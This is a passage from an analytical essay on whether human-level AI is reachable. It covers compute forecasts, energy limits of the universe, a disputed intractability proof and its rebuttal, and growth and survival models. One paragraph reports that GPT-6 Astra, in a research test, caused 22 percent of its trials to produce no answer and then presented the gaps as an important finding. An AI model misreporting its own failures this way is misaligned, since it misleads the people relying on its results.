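To turn these amounts into dates, Cotra estimated how quickly computing would become cheaper, how much more companies would spend on it, and how quickly better algorithms would reduce the amount needed. Cotra (2022) later summarized the result as about a 15 percent chance of transformative AI by 2036 and a median date of about 2050.

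That now looks too late. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, from February 2026, credits her with predicting the growth in spending and the fall in prices fairly well. Her large error was expecting better algorithms to make training about 30 percent more efficient each year, when the actual gain was about 200 percent. She had relied mainly on a study of one image-recognition task that was already easy and so had less room for improvement than tasks at the frontier. She had said she researched this part of the forecast least.

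With everything included, she expected effective training compute to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it grew about 10.7-fold. Over five years, the first rate multiplies compute by about 600 and the second by about 140,000.

The forecaster Eliezer Yudkowsky raised a different objection, that some new kind of method would make the whole calculation irrelevant. According to Astral Codex Ten, no such method had appeared by early 2026, and progress had stayed smooth enough to measure in computing operations. This supports Cotra's approach but not any particular anchor, because nobody can check an anchor until someone builds the system it describes.

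### What 10^26 operations can buy

The AI company Anthropic used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, according to its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. On the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) pointed out in *backslashN's Shortform* that this total includes reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practices tasks. A reply noted that Anthropic's largest models could still have used more, because the claim covers only "most" of the models.

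If algorithms became three times as efficient every year from 2020 to 2026, they improved about 700-fold, so 10^26 operations in 2026 were roughly equivalent to 7 × 10^28 in 2020. That is above Cotra's lifetime anchor and about a thousandth of her smallest network anchor.

The best AI systems of 2026 are extremely good at mathematics. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 98 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult problems. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, also reports that the model has helped solve long-standing open problems.

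Testers disagree about how capable the GPT-6 Astra models are at software engineering. The newsletter Latent Space, which had early access to GPT-6 Astra, used it for practical work and judged it fully capable as an AI engineer. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, found that it set a record on Epoch AI's index for mathematics but trailed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on the index for software. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-6 Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 206 tasks from 11 fields, including law, biology and chip design. It came first, but they called it bad at software engineering.

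AI models fall further short on ordinary office work. In October 2026, Hong, Burnham and Bye gave leading models tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly and graded the results as they would an employee's (*We tried to automate Epoch*, 2026). Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting 65 percent of the requirements on average. Epoch would have rejected or revised every output if a person had submitted it.

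In one small research experiment, GPT-6 Astra set such a low limit on answer length that 22 percent of its trials produced no answer. It then reported the missing answers as an important finding about the models it was testing. Hong and colleagues found that the models they tested generally did better at clearly defined tasks than at ones that call for judgment. They had dropped the task of making a basic chart from the test because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right in one attempt.

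A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, and again none met the standard for employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent and Fable 5.2 82 percent, although the two score about the same on Epoch's index of standard tests. Two Claude models analyzed a data center as well as a contractor would. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and preferred their own work to better work by people.

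AI systems trained with 10^26 operations, or somewhat more for the largest models, do some intellectual work better than nearly anyone and other work worse than an ordinary employee. They fall short of human-level AI, which has to do essentially all intellectual work. Nobody knows how much more computing human-level AI would take, or whether better algorithms could achieve it without more.

### The need beside the budget

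A floating-point operation takes about 10^−12 joules, based on Reilly and Lloyd's figure for modern transistors. Current AI chips use a similar amount, since each draws roughly a kilowatt and performs roughly 10^15 operations a second. The same operation would take about 3 × 10^−17 joules at the Landauer limit and room temperature.

On present chips, 10^26 operations take about 10^14 joules, which a 65-megawatt data center uses in about 18 days. A perfectly efficient computer would need about 800 kilowatt-hours for the same work, close to a month's electricity for an American home.

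Repeating all of evolution's computing with present chips would take 10^29 joules. That is as much energy as the Sun radiates in about four and a half minutes, or as the world would use in about 160 million years at the present rate. If the task needed 10^41 operations, a civilization confined to the Earth could not supply the energy without much better hardware or algorithms. At the Landauer limit, the energy needed would fall to 3 × 10^24 joules, about six months of the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

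The table compares both amounts with the energy supplies calculated earlier, assuming present-day chips. The last two columns show how many times each supply could power the computing.

| Energy supply | Operations with present chips | Compared with 10^26 | Compared with 10^41 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 65-megawatt data center for five years | 10^28 | 100 times | Too small by a factor of 10^13 |
| The Sun's remaining output | 8 × 10^55 | 8 × 10^29 times | 8 × 10^14 times |
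| The Milky Way's starlight for a trillion years | 10^69 | 10^43 times | 10^28 times |
| All the energy in Krauss and Starkman's calculation | 3.5 × 10^79 | 3.5 × 10^53 times | 3.5 × 10^38 times |

Even if human-level AI needed as much computing as the evolution anchor estimates, the Sun alone could power about 10^15 times that amount, and all the collectable energy could power about 10^38 times. Perfectly efficient computers at room temperature would raise both figures by a factor of 10^4 to 10^5. Computing at the horizon temperature would raise the larger figure to about 10^75, but there is enough energy without that gain.

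Running the finished system takes little extra energy. At Carlsmith's central figure of 10^15 operations a second, one system would draw about a kilowatt on present chips. At 10^21 it would draw a gigawatt, the output of a large power station, and running it for a thousand years would take only about 3 × 10^19 joules.

### How pessimistic one would have to be

The figure of 10^41 could be much too low. Cotra gave a 10 percent chance that the task needs more computing than evolution did, and she thought 25 percent would be defensible. The margin should therefore be tested against less favorable assumptions.

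If nervous systems do a million times more computing than Cotra assumed, the total rises to 10^47. That factor of a million is the gap between Carlsmith's central figure and the level he thought would probably be enough. Cotra's figure also counts only nervous systems. She noted that simulating the earliest animals' DNA might take more computing than simulating their nerves, and evolution also needed bodies and surroundings. If including these multiplied the total by another million, it would be 10^53. If researchers then failed a thousand times before they succeeded, it would be 10^56.

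With present chips, this much computing would take slightly more energy than the Sun has left to emit. Perfectly efficient computers could do it with about 1/30,000 of the Sun's remaining output. The total energy in Krauss and Starkman's calculation is about 10²³ times what present chips would need.

A harder problem is that evolution may have been lucky. Only creatures that evolved intelligence can ask how likely it was to evolve, so they would find it in their own past even if it almost never happens. If it happens once in 10^24 attempts, about one attempt for every star in the observable universe on a high estimate, researchers who had to repeat evolution blindly would need 10^24 runs. On its own, this raises the estimate from 10^41 operations to 10^65, still well within the largest budget. With all the earlier assumptions included, the total is 10^80 operations, about three times what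 present chips could do with all the collectable energy. Perfectly efficient computers at room temperature could still do 10,000 times that many operations with the same energy.

Developing human-level AI would therefore use up the universe's computing budget only if several extreme assumptions all held and hardware never improved. There are good reasons to reject those assumptions. Researchers can study working brains instead of searching blindly. Also, if human abilities required anything like 10^80 operations, it would be surprising for systems built with about 10^26 to come as close as they have. The remaining abilities might be much the hardest to obtain, which weakens this second argument, but they would have to be more than 10^50 times harder.

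Each of these assumptions multiplies the computing needed by a fixed amount. The margin would not guarantee enough computing if the need instead grew exponentially with the difficulty of the task, as it does in the search for a secret key.

### When human-level AI might arrive

Some people think human-level AI has arrived. When GPT-6 Astra launched, Latent Space reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said artificial general intelligence (AGI) was here. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, thinks Fable 5.2 is "almost" there. He defines AGI as an AI "as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks" that people can do with a computer. He points out that this excludes dealing with other people and the physical world, as well as most actual jobs. A system could meet his definition without being able to do essentially all intellectual work.

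Most forecasts put human-level AI somewhat later. In February 2026, Astral Codex Ten described the forecasts under debate as ranging from the late 2020s to the 2040s. Tom Davidson's 2023 version of Cotra's model, which allows for AI speeding up its own development, gave a median of 2043. In 2025, John Crox put measured growth rates into Davidson's model and got 2030. Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, tried to automate his own job in February 2026, and the AI failed every task. He forecast that this would change by the end of the decade.

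Researchers as a group have been more cautious. In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published in AI. Their combined answers gave a 50 percent chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but a 50 percent chance that every occupation would be fully automatable only by 2116. The two questions describe nearly the same achievement, so the almost 70-year gap suggests that wording strongly affects such answers. The survey also predates the systems of 2026.

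The latest of these dates, 2116, is 90 years away. Even the collapse that Luu and colleagues proposed is about 200 million times further off, so a forecast would have to be wrong by that factor before the end of the universe could affect it.

People who expect human-level AI much later mostly think that present methods will fail and a different approach will be needed, which could delay it without making it impossible. Others say that AI will never match the human mind. Some researchers in this group argue that building a human-like mind would take so much computing that the universe could not supply enough energy for it.

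## The claim that no feasible amount of computing is enough

The strongest published argument that resource limits rule out human-level AI is in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024). The six researchers, who work in cognitive science, computer science and philosophy, accept that thinking is a form of computation, as Harris does, but deny that people can therefore build a thinking machine in practice. They argue that training a machine to behave like a person is intractable, meaning the resources needed grow so fast with the complexity of the situations the machine must handle that no realistic amount of time or data is enough.

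If they are right, even the enormous margins in the energy budget offer no reassurance.

### How fast an intractable problem grows

A problem is intractable if a computer could solve it in principle but would need resources that grow faster than any polynomial in the size of the problem, *n*. A polynomial is an expression such as *n*³. The table compares *n*³ with 2^*n* and *n*^(log₂ *n*), which both eventually overtake every polynomial. Trying every string of *n* binary digits takes 2^*n* steps. The expression *n*^(log₂ *n*) grows more slowly than 2^*n*.

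| Size *n* | *n*³ | *n*^(log₂ *n*) | 2^*n* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 10^6 | 2 × 10^13 | 10^30 |
| 400 | 6 × 10^7 | 3 × 10^22 | 2.6 × 10^120 |
| 10,000 | 10^12 | 10^53 | 10^3,010 |
| 1,000,000 | 10^18 | 4 × 10^119 | 10^301,030 |

The largest limit in Krauss and Starkman's calculation is about 10^120 bit erasures. A blind search over 400 bits, the length of about 50 characters of text, would use up all of them even if each test erased only one bit.

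More data would not help with a search like this. Suppose an unknown program of 400 bits produces the data, and any wrong program matches each observation half the time. After 420 observations, the chance that even one wrong program still fits them all is at most 2^400/2^420, or about one in a million. So a few hundred observations are enough to identify the program, but finding it by checking every candidate would use up the universe's energy. Whether efficient algorithms can learn as much as the data allow is a central question in computer science and statistics, according to *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness* (Blanc, Koch and colleagues, 2025).

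### The learning problem

Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who wants to build a human-like AI from examples of human behavior. Each example pairs a situation with something a person might do in it. Ingenia can collect as many examples as time allows and must produce a program that responds to new situations as a person might.

In the formal version, a situation is a string of *n* bits and a behavior is a string of some fixed length. For each situation *s*, some set *B*ₛ of all the possible behaviors *B* counts as human-like. The program may be no longer than *K* bits. It succeeds if the probability that it picks a human-like behavior is at least

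|*B*ₛ|/|*B*| + *ε*(*n*),

where the fraction is the success rate of random guessing and *ε*(*n*) is a small advantage. The advantage may shrink as situations become more complex, but no faster than 1 divided by some polynomial in *n*.

This is a very low bar. If 10 of 1,000 possible behaviors are human-like, guessing succeeds 1 percent of the time. With *n* = 100 and an advantage of 1/*n*², the program needs to succeed only 1.01 percent of the time. The engineer's method doesn't have to find such a program reliably, as long as its chance of finding one also doesn't shrink too fast as *n* grows.

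The engineer also has advantages that real engineers lack. The examples contain no errors or bias, the engineer can use any present or future learning method, and a suitable program certainly exists. The proof works even if every candidate program runs quickly, so the difficulty is finding a human-like program, not running it. Van Rooij and colleagues reason that if the task is intractable under these conditions, it must be at least as hard in real life.

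### The proof

The proof relies on a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. A computer receives examples that each consist of *n* bits and a label, 0 or 1. It also has a guarantee that one of two descriptions is true:

- In the perfect case, some fast program of at most *k* bits always predicts the label correctly.
- In the chance case, no program of at most *k* bits does noticeably better than a coin toss.

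The computer has to decide which case it is in. Hirahara (2022), in *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP*, proved that a closely related learning problem is NP-hard. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, and an NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in the class. Van Rooij and colleagues derive from Hirahara's proof that Perfect-vs-Chance is also hard, even though the cases are so different.

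Van Rooij and colleagues then argue by contradiction:

1. Suppose that a fast method exists for Dr. Ingenia's problem.
2. Take any instance of Perfect-vs-Chance and give its examples to this method, treating the *n* bits as a situation and the label as a behavior. Set the size limit *K* equal to *k*.
3. Run the method many times, and test each program it produces on new examples.
4. If the best program clearly beats a coin toss, answer "perfect". Otherwise answer "chance".

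In the perfect case a good program exists, so the method will sometimes find one that beats guessing. If it succeeds in one run out of 100, 500 runs have a better than 99 percent chance of producing at least one success. If that program is right 51 percent of the time, a million new examples are easily enough to distinguish it from a coin toss. In the chance case no program beats guessing, so every program fails this test. Running the method repeatedly and testing the programs it finds would therefore solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly. Since Perfect-vs-Chance is intractable, the fast method cannot exist.

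The conclusion depends on the conjecture that P ≠ NP, which means that some problems whose solutions can be checked quickly cannot be solved quickly. Because Hirahara's proof uses random choices, the conclusion also requires that randomness not make NP problems easy. Most computer scientists believe both, but neither has been proved.

### What van Rooij and colleagues conclude

They use the theorem to argue against the claim that human-level AI is inevitable. They argue that building such an AI amounts to searching for an object among many possibilities. In their view, anyone who says the search is bound to succeed must have a feasible procedure that is sure to find the object, and the theorem shows that none exists. They consider it astronomically unlikely that any system built in the next few decades will resemble a human mind.

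In their view, dividing the work into parts would not help. If engineers could feasibly model each human ability and combine the models, they could feasibly model the whole mind, which the theorem rules out.

Van Rooij and colleagues call existing AI systems that seem human-like "decoys". They argue that any such system came either from a fast procedure or from a slow one that someone stopped early, so it cannot have solved the problem and must be "wrong in exponentially many situations", however impressive it looks. They accept that learning may succeed in very simple situations, but say that the computing required becomes astronomical as situations approach the complexity of real life.

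Even if the theorem applies to human behavior, it doesn't give a number of operations. The number of operations for an intractable problem can grow as in the third column of the table, in which case the limit of 10^120 would be enough for situations up to about a million bits long, the length of a short book. Some computer scientists conjecture that many NP-hard problems take exponential time, but someone would still have to calculate what that implies for this learning problem. To show that the universe has too little energy, they would have to specify the number of operations needed at the complexity of human-level work.

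### Guerzhoy's objection

In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024), Michael Guerzhoy of the University of Toronto argues that the proof concerns a different problem from the one in its conclusion. Guerzhoy points out that nothing in the mathematics refers to people, and the examples can come from any source that a fast program can imitate. Replacing "human behavior" with "the correct labels for photographs in ImageNet", a standard collection of images, would leave every step the same. The proof would then show that no computer can feasibly learn to label those photographs, but computers have done so since 2012.

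He gives an even simpler example. A computer can easily learn to separate dark images from bright ones by their average brightness. The same reasoning would make this task intractable too, so there must be an error in applying the theorem to particular tasks.

Guerzhoy locates the error in how van Rooij and colleagues treat *D*, the source of the examples. Their informal account takes *D* to be human behavior, but their proof requires the learning method to work for any *D*, because the method must handle the examples from any instance of Perfect-vs-Chance. A method that works on human behavior might fail on those instances, in which case there is no contradiction. The proof establishes only that no fast method can learn from every possible source, which was already well known.

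Human behavior is far from arbitrary. Someone predicting a person's chess moves can ignore all the illegal ones, and natural images have a structure that random dots lack. According to Guerzhoy, van Rooij has emphasized that the proof allows only sources that a fast program can sample, not completely arbitrary ones. Guerzhoy replies that this restriction excludes too little. It still allows sources that produce strings no person would write, or labels computed with a cryptographic hash function, a formula designed to make its outputs unpredictable.

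The objection defeats the published proof. The theorem doesn't establish a minimum difficulty for the real task, because it requires the engineer's method to work on every source, which makes the task much harder. Van Rooij and colleagues say that their idealized conditions make the task easier than the real one, which is true in several other respects.

Another difficulty is that the proof depends on the limit on program size. In the chance case, no program of up to *k* bits beats a coin toss, but a much longer one might. If the learning method could return that longer program, its success would no longer show which case the computer was in, and the proof would fail. Hirahara describes his result as lying between "proper" learning, which restricts the form of the answer, and "improper" learning, which does not. Engineers who can use a program much larger than the smallest one that would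 work are closer to improper learning.

### Hard in general, easy in particular

If P ≠ NP, no fast method solves every instance of an NP-hard problem, but some instances, or even most, may still be easy. Guerzhoy's example is SAT, an NP-hard problem that asks whether each statement on a list can be labeled true or false so that every condition on a second list holds. A typical condition is "A or B or C". SAT is easy when each condition mentions at most two statements. The condition "A or B", for example, means that B must be true if A is false. A computer can follow these implications from statement to statement and quickly find out whether they conflict.

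The forum post *10 quick takes about AGI* makes the same point and lists ways around a hard problem, such as using a regularity in the particular instance, accepting an approximate answer, or avoiding the problem altogether. Using a regularity gets around the theorem, because the theorem covers only methods that work on every source. Accepting an approximate answer doesn't, because the theorem applies even to programs that do barely better than guessing.

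A learning system exploits regularities through its inductive bias, its built-in tendency to find some patterns more readily than others. For example, the networks that first did well on ImageNet apply the same small filter at every position in an image. Connecting each pixel of a 100-by-100 image to each of 10,000 units would take 100 million adjustable numbers, but a three-by-three filter has nine. This design works because an edge looks the same in one corner of a photograph as in another, and it would be of little use on images with scrambled pixels.

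This is also why the size of a network doesn't determine how much computing it takes to train. A network with 10 million parameters of 32 bits each has 2^320,000,000 possible settings. Trying them all is infeasible, but engineers routinely train networks of this size because they use the network's errors on training examples to choose each adjustment.

Theorists do not know whether NP problems are also hard on average, which would be a stronger reason for pessimism. Hirahara notes that a mild improvement of his result would exclude "Heuristica", a hypothetical world in which NP problems are hard in the worst case but easy on average. In *A Sharp Characterization of Pessiland*, Hirahara and Nanashima proved that NP is hard on average exactly when a certain learning task is. The task is to estimate the length of the shortest program that fits the data well, even if no program fits perfectly.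 But even a proof that learning is hard on average would not settle whether human behavior is hard to learn.

### The later restatement

Van Rooij and Guest repeated the claim in a 2026 article in *Current Directions in Psychological Science*. In the preprint, *Combining Psychology with Artificial Intelligence*, they treat the theorem as settled. They write that the Sun will die before machine learning creates artificial general intelligence, and that machine learning will not produce a feasible account of general human abilities. They don't cite Guerzhoy or answer his objection in the preprint.

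According to one footnote, AI systems may predict or imitate human performance on "well-circumscribed tasks" but cannot do so across all domains. This narrower claim is easier to reconcile with what AI can do, but nothing in the proof separates the two kinds of task. The proof would be the same if the labels in Perfect-vs-Chance came from a single narrow task.

The theorem also doesn't fully support the comparison with the Sun. On present chips, the Sun's remaining output could power about 8 × 10^55 operations, enough for a blind search over 185 bits. The theorem doesn't establish whether learning to behave like a person takes more computing than that.

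### Evolution and childhood

Human intelligence exists, so some physical process produced it with limited resources. Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, uses this fact against anyone who thinks that producing creatures with human-level language is intractable. He argues that they must accept either that P = NP or that the evolution of people was an exponentially unlikely event that people observe only because they would not exist without it. He would sooner doubt that P ≠ NP than believe in such luck. A less drastic option is to conclude that producing such creatures was never intractable.

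Van Rooij and colleagues could answer that evolution didn't solve the problem in their theorem. Evolution had no target and no examples of human behavior to match, and it produced one of many kinds of intelligent creature that might have appeared. This defends the theorem well but weakens the conclusion about AI, because engineers don't have to match a given set of examples either. If evolution could produce human abilities without solving the intractable problem, other processes might too.

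Defenders of the claim could also argue that human intelligence evolved only by great luck. On Cotra's estimate, repeating evolution would exceed the room-temperature budget of 10^84 operations only if fewer than one attempt in 10^43 led to human intelligence. With one attempt for each star, minds like ours would then arise about once in 10^19 regions the size of the observable universe. This is possible if the universe is vast enough, but no independent evidence suggests that the odds are so low.

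Childhood resembles the learning problem more closely. Children learn to speak and behave like the people around them, largely from examples, in less than twenty years and on very little energy. They can do this because they inherit a brain suited to the task, which gives them a good inductive bias. Human behavior is therefore learnable by at least one kind of learner.

The remaining defense is that engineers may never find a bias as good as a child's. Guerzhoy agrees that this could happen, but the theorem does not address how hard it is to discover a good design.

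### What the AI of 2026 shows

Results can show whether learning from people takes as much computation in practice as van Rooij and colleagues suggest, although no finite set of results can refute a theorem about how the required computation grows without limit.

If the computing needed for learning were proportional to 2^*n*, adding more would achieve almost nothing. Effective training compute grew about 140,000-fold, or about 2^17, over five years. That growth would have allowed AI systems to handle situations only 17 bits longer, which is about two more characters of text. Over roughly that time, systems progressed from GPT-3 to models that help solve open problems in mathematics. The computing needed for learning therefore does not double with each added bit in the situations that people have tried.

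The systems also seem to meet the theorem's low standard, although Van Rooij and colleagues say that existing AI fails to match human behavior even slightly better than chance. Very few of all the possible strings of text are sensible replies to a question, so a system that gave a humanlike reply to just one question in a hundred would do far better than chance. Today's chatbots do this much more often. The claim could still be true of situations far more complex than a conversation, but then it has little bearing on the systems people use.

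Some evidence fits their view better. They expect rigorous tests to reveal large errors, and when Epoch AI tested leading models on its own staff's work, none met the standard for employees on any task. But unfinished systems would also fail such tests, even if the remaining problems were tractable. If the problem is intractable, the errors should persist on long and varied tasks however much computing engineers use, whereas an unfinished technology should keep improving.

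Van Rooij and colleagues say that anyone who finds an AI very human-like is not testing it critically enough. This makes their view hard to test, because any success can be dismissed as the result of a weak test. Their warning to psychologists against treating AI systems as models of the mind is more convincing, since a machine can do human work by methods no person uses. But this also means that what they call a "decoy" could be human-level AI, which requires human abilities but not human-like errors or ways of thinking.

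Progress on practical problems is compatible with P ≠ NP. *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026), a post on the computing theory blog Computational Complexity, observes that AI now provides most of the benefits people expected from P = NP, while cryptographic codes remain unbroken. One would expect both if many useful problems have structure that a computer can exploit and codes are designed to have none.

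### What a valid proof would require

To repair the proof, someone would first have to define human-like behavior mathematically. Guerzhoy doubts that anyone can rigorously connect a hard problem to human behavior without such a definition. The definition would also have to specify how situations become more complex as *n* grows, because intractability is a property of a family of problems, not a single task of fixed size.

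The proof would then have to show that this particular family is hard to learn. One approach is to look within human behavior for algorithms that are hard to learn, such as encryption, which people can carry out with pencil and paper. Nobody can feasibly predict the output of a good code without the key. Guerzhoy responds that the algorithm may be easy to learn if the data include the intermediate steps. If the data leave out both the steps and the key, a machine will certainly fail, but no person could predict the output under those conditions either, so the failure would not put the machine below human level. A repaired proof must identify something that people can do, that human-level AI needs, and that no feasible method can learn.

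An argument for this claim would also have to show either that no inductive bias makes the task feasible or that engineers could not feasibly find one that does. To rule out human-level AI, it would have to cover programs much larger than the smallest adequate one, and methods that don't rely on examples of human behavior, such as practicing on problems whose answers a computer can check. And to establish that the universe's energy is the obstacle, it would have to show that reaching the human level takes more than about 10^84 operations, or 10^116 if computers can run at the horizon temperature.

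Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have proved the opposite. He agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has shown human-level AI to be inevitable. He also thinks that if anyone ever demonstrates a system with human-level language, they will probably do so before anyone formally proves that such a system is possible.

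## How slow progress could be, and how long fast growth could last

If human-level AI needs only a feasible amount of computing, the energy supply is ample, but very slow progress could still fail to produce it before the heat death of the universe. Fast progress can't last long, because growth that keeps doubling soon reaches physical limits.

### The slowest pace that would be enough

Suppose human-level AI needs 10^41 operations, Cotra's estimate of the computation done by all of evolution, and current systems use 10^26. The gap is a factor of 10^15, or fifteen tenfold improvements in effective computing. These could come from better chips, better algorithms or more spending.

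Ordinary stars will shine for about 10^14 years. Closing the gap in that time at a steady pace would take one tenfold improvement every 7 trillion years. Over an 80-year life, the improvement would be about three parts in 100 billion, which no test could detect.

Effective training compute recently grew about 10.7-fold a year, so a tenfold improvement took about one year. Progress could become trillions of times slower and still be fast enough to reach human-level AI before heat death. Even the pace of the Stone Age, when toolmakers kept much the same handaxe design for more than a million years, would be fast enough. If each tenfold improvement took two million years, all fifteen would take 30 million years.

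A harder target makes little difference to the required pace. If the task needed 10^80 operations, it would take 54 tenfold improvements, one every 1.9 trillion years. An earlier deadline matters more. If the universe collapsed in 20 billion years, one of the original fifteen improvements would be needed every 1.3 billion years.

### Progress that never stops and never arrives

These figures assume a steady pace. If progress keeps slowing down, it can continue forever and still fall short.

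Suppose the first century brings five of the fifteen improvements and each later century brings half as much progress as the one before. The total is 5 + 2.5 + 1.25 + ..., which gets closer and closer to 10 but never passes it. People would improve their machines every century but never reach fifteen improvements. The claim that any progress is enough is therefore false, even with unlimited time and energy.

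Progress can grow without limit even if each century adds less than the one before. This would happen if the second century brought half as much progress as the first, the third century a third as much, the fourth a quarter as much, and so on. If the first century brought five improvements, the total would pass fifteen in the eleventh century.

Starting from a tenth of an improvement, the same pattern would reach fifteen only after about 10^67 years, long after the stars had gone out. Heat death would decide the outcome here, because the civilization would succeed if it had unlimited time.

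### What happens when researchers become scarce

*The End of Economic Growth?* (Jones, 2022) examines one reason progress might slow down like this. Women in rich countries have fewer than two children on average, so the world's population may eventually shrink. In many models of economic growth, people discover the ideas that raise living standards, so a smaller population discovers fewer of them.

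In Jones's simplest model, the growth rate of knowledge, *A*, is proportional to the population, *N*:

(d*A*/d*t*)/*A* = *αN*,

where *α* measures how productive people are at finding ideas. If the population shrinks at a rate *η*, the growth rate of knowledge shrinks at the same rate. Adding up all future growth gives

final *A* / present *A* = e^(*g*/*η*),

where *g* is the present growth rate. If both rates are 1 percent a year, knowledge and income per person level off at e, or about 2.7, times their present values. Half of that gain arrives within about a century.

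Jones's second model allows for ideas becoming harder to find as knowledge accumulates:

(d*A*/d*t*)/*A* = *αN*^*λ* *A*^(−*β*).

A larger *β* means that ideas become harder to find at a faster rate. If *λ* is below 1, doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the flow of ideas. With values of *β* between 2 and 3, which Jones drew from case studies of research, income levels off at only 60 to 90 percent more than it is today.

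The ceiling depends on how fast progress is before the decline begins. In the simpler model, fifteen tenfold improvements require the initial growth rate, *g*, to be at least 34.5 times the rate of population decline, *η*, because ln(10^15) is 34.5. An economy growing at 1 percent a year would meet this condition only if its population shrank by less than 0.03 percent a year. AI has been improving much faster than the economy, and if its recent growth rate followed the same formula, a population decline of 1 percent a year would still allow improvement by a factor of about 10^103.

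Jones's conclusion changes if the population stays constant, because people then keep finding ideas and knowledge grows without limit, though more and more slowly. In the second model, knowledge after *t* years is (1 + *βgt*)^(1/*β*) times its present level, where *g* is the present growth rate. The table shows how long each tenfold improvement would take with *β* = 3 and *g* = 1 percent a year.

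| Tenfold improvements in total | Years from now |
|---|---|
| 1 | 33,000 |
| 2 | 33 million |
| 3 | 33 billion |
| 4 | 33 trillion |
| 5 | 3 × 10^16 |

The fourth improvement would come while the last ordinary stars were still burning, and the fifth after they had burned out. All fifteen would take about 3 × 10^46 years. So heat death could stop a civilization from reaching a distant goal if its research workforce never grew and new ideas kept getting harder to find at this rate.

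AI research probably doesn't fit this description. Jones's values describe the whole economy, whereas effective training compute increased tenfold about five times in five years. But some of that growth came from companies spending much more, and spending cannot keep growing at that rate.

Steady growth requires ever more research. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) assumes that research effort grows by 4 percent a year. Under Jones's second formula, technology then improves by 1.25 percent a year. At that rate, fifteen tenfold improvements would take about 2,800 years, and research effort would have to grow by a factor of about 10^48 over that time. No human population could do this much research, so machines would have to do nearly all of it.

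Jones mentions AI as one way living standards could keep rising while the population falls. AI systems below the human level can already do some research, so this argument is not circular. But *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that extra researchers eventually have almost nothing useful to do, because progress has to wait for experiments that can only be run one after another.

*From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* (2026) presents a more recent model with a more optimistic result for a shrinking population. In the model, productivity and output can outpace the population if research contributes strongly enough to growth. This is weaker than growth without limit, which a distant goal might require.

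Knowledge can also be lost. Jones cites Tasmania, where the stock of technology declined over thousands of years. If knowledge decayed at a steady rate while the population shrank, living standards would fall instead of leveling off. The economist who described the Tasmanian case thought such losses mattered little for the world as a whole.

Jones stresses that these models are not forecasts. In any case, a population that kept shrinking would not last until heat death. At 1 percent a year, eight billion people would fall to one in about 2,300 years.

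### Many abilities instead of one scale

So far, the argument has used a single number for the distance to human-level AI. One objection is that intelligence consists of many abilities, and a machine can gain some of them without getting any closer to the others. GPT-6 Astra, for example, is much better at difficult mathematics than at ordinary office work.

To allow for this in the argument, let *D*ᵢ be the distance left to cover in ability *i*, and let *r*ᵢ be the yearly progress in it. Human-level AI then arrives when the last ability reaches human level, which takes the largest of the times *D*ᵢ/*r*ᵢ. If progress in one necessary ability is zero, human-level AI never arrives, even if the machine's average score rises every year.

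"Any progress" is therefore too weak a condition, because the argument needs progress in every ability that human-level AI requires. This does not make the goal impossible, since human-level AI means doing a range of tasks and people can measure progress on each. But rapid progress in mathematics is weak evidence about when human-level AI will arrive if some other ability is barely improving.

### Why something else would probably end progress first

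A civilization that needs trillions of years to reach human-level AI must survive that long. If the chance of a disaster that ends progress is *h* each year, the chance of lasting *T* years is (1 − *h*)^*T*, or about e^(−*hT*). This equals one half when *h* = ln 2/*T*. To have an even chance of lasting 10^14 years, a civilization must keep the yearly risk below about 7 × 10^−15, or one in 140 trillion.

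Published estimates of the actual risk are far higher. Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) puts the chance of an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or another disaster that permanently destroys humanity's potential, at about one in six over the next hundred years. That is about 0.18 percent a year, roughly 260 billion times too high for an even chance of lasting 10^14 years. Ord puts the risk from natural causes, such as asteroids and volcanoes, at about one in 10,000 per century, which is still more than 100 million times too high.

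These are one philosopher's judgments, and nobody can check them against a record of past extinctions of civilizations. But the conclusion would hold even if Ord had overestimated the natural risk a thousandfold, because the actual risk would still be more than 100,000 times too high.

The next table gives the slowest pace that would complete fifteen tenfold improvements before each deadline. In the first two rows, the deadline is the length of time a civilization has a 50% chance of surviving if the risk never changes.

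| Deadline | Years available | Years per tenfold improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Even chance of survival at one in six per century | 380 | 25 |
| Even chance of survival at one in 10,000 per century | 690,000 | 46,000 |
| The Earth becomes too hot | 10^9 | 67 million |
| The universe collapses, if it does | 2 × 10^10 | 1.3 billion |
| The last ordinary stars burn out | 10^14 | 7 trillion |

For someone who wants a better than even chance of success, the risk of disaster therefore sets a much higher minimum pace than heat death does. Recent progress has still been about 25 times faster than the minimum in the strictest row.

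The risk might not stay constant. If it is one in six this century and the yearly risk then halves every century, the total future risk is finite, and the chance of surviving forever is (5/6)^2, or about 69 percent. A civilization could also spread out so no single disaster could destroy all of it. Ord argues that independent settlements around many stars would make it far more durable, although war or a harmful ideology could still spread among settlements in contact.

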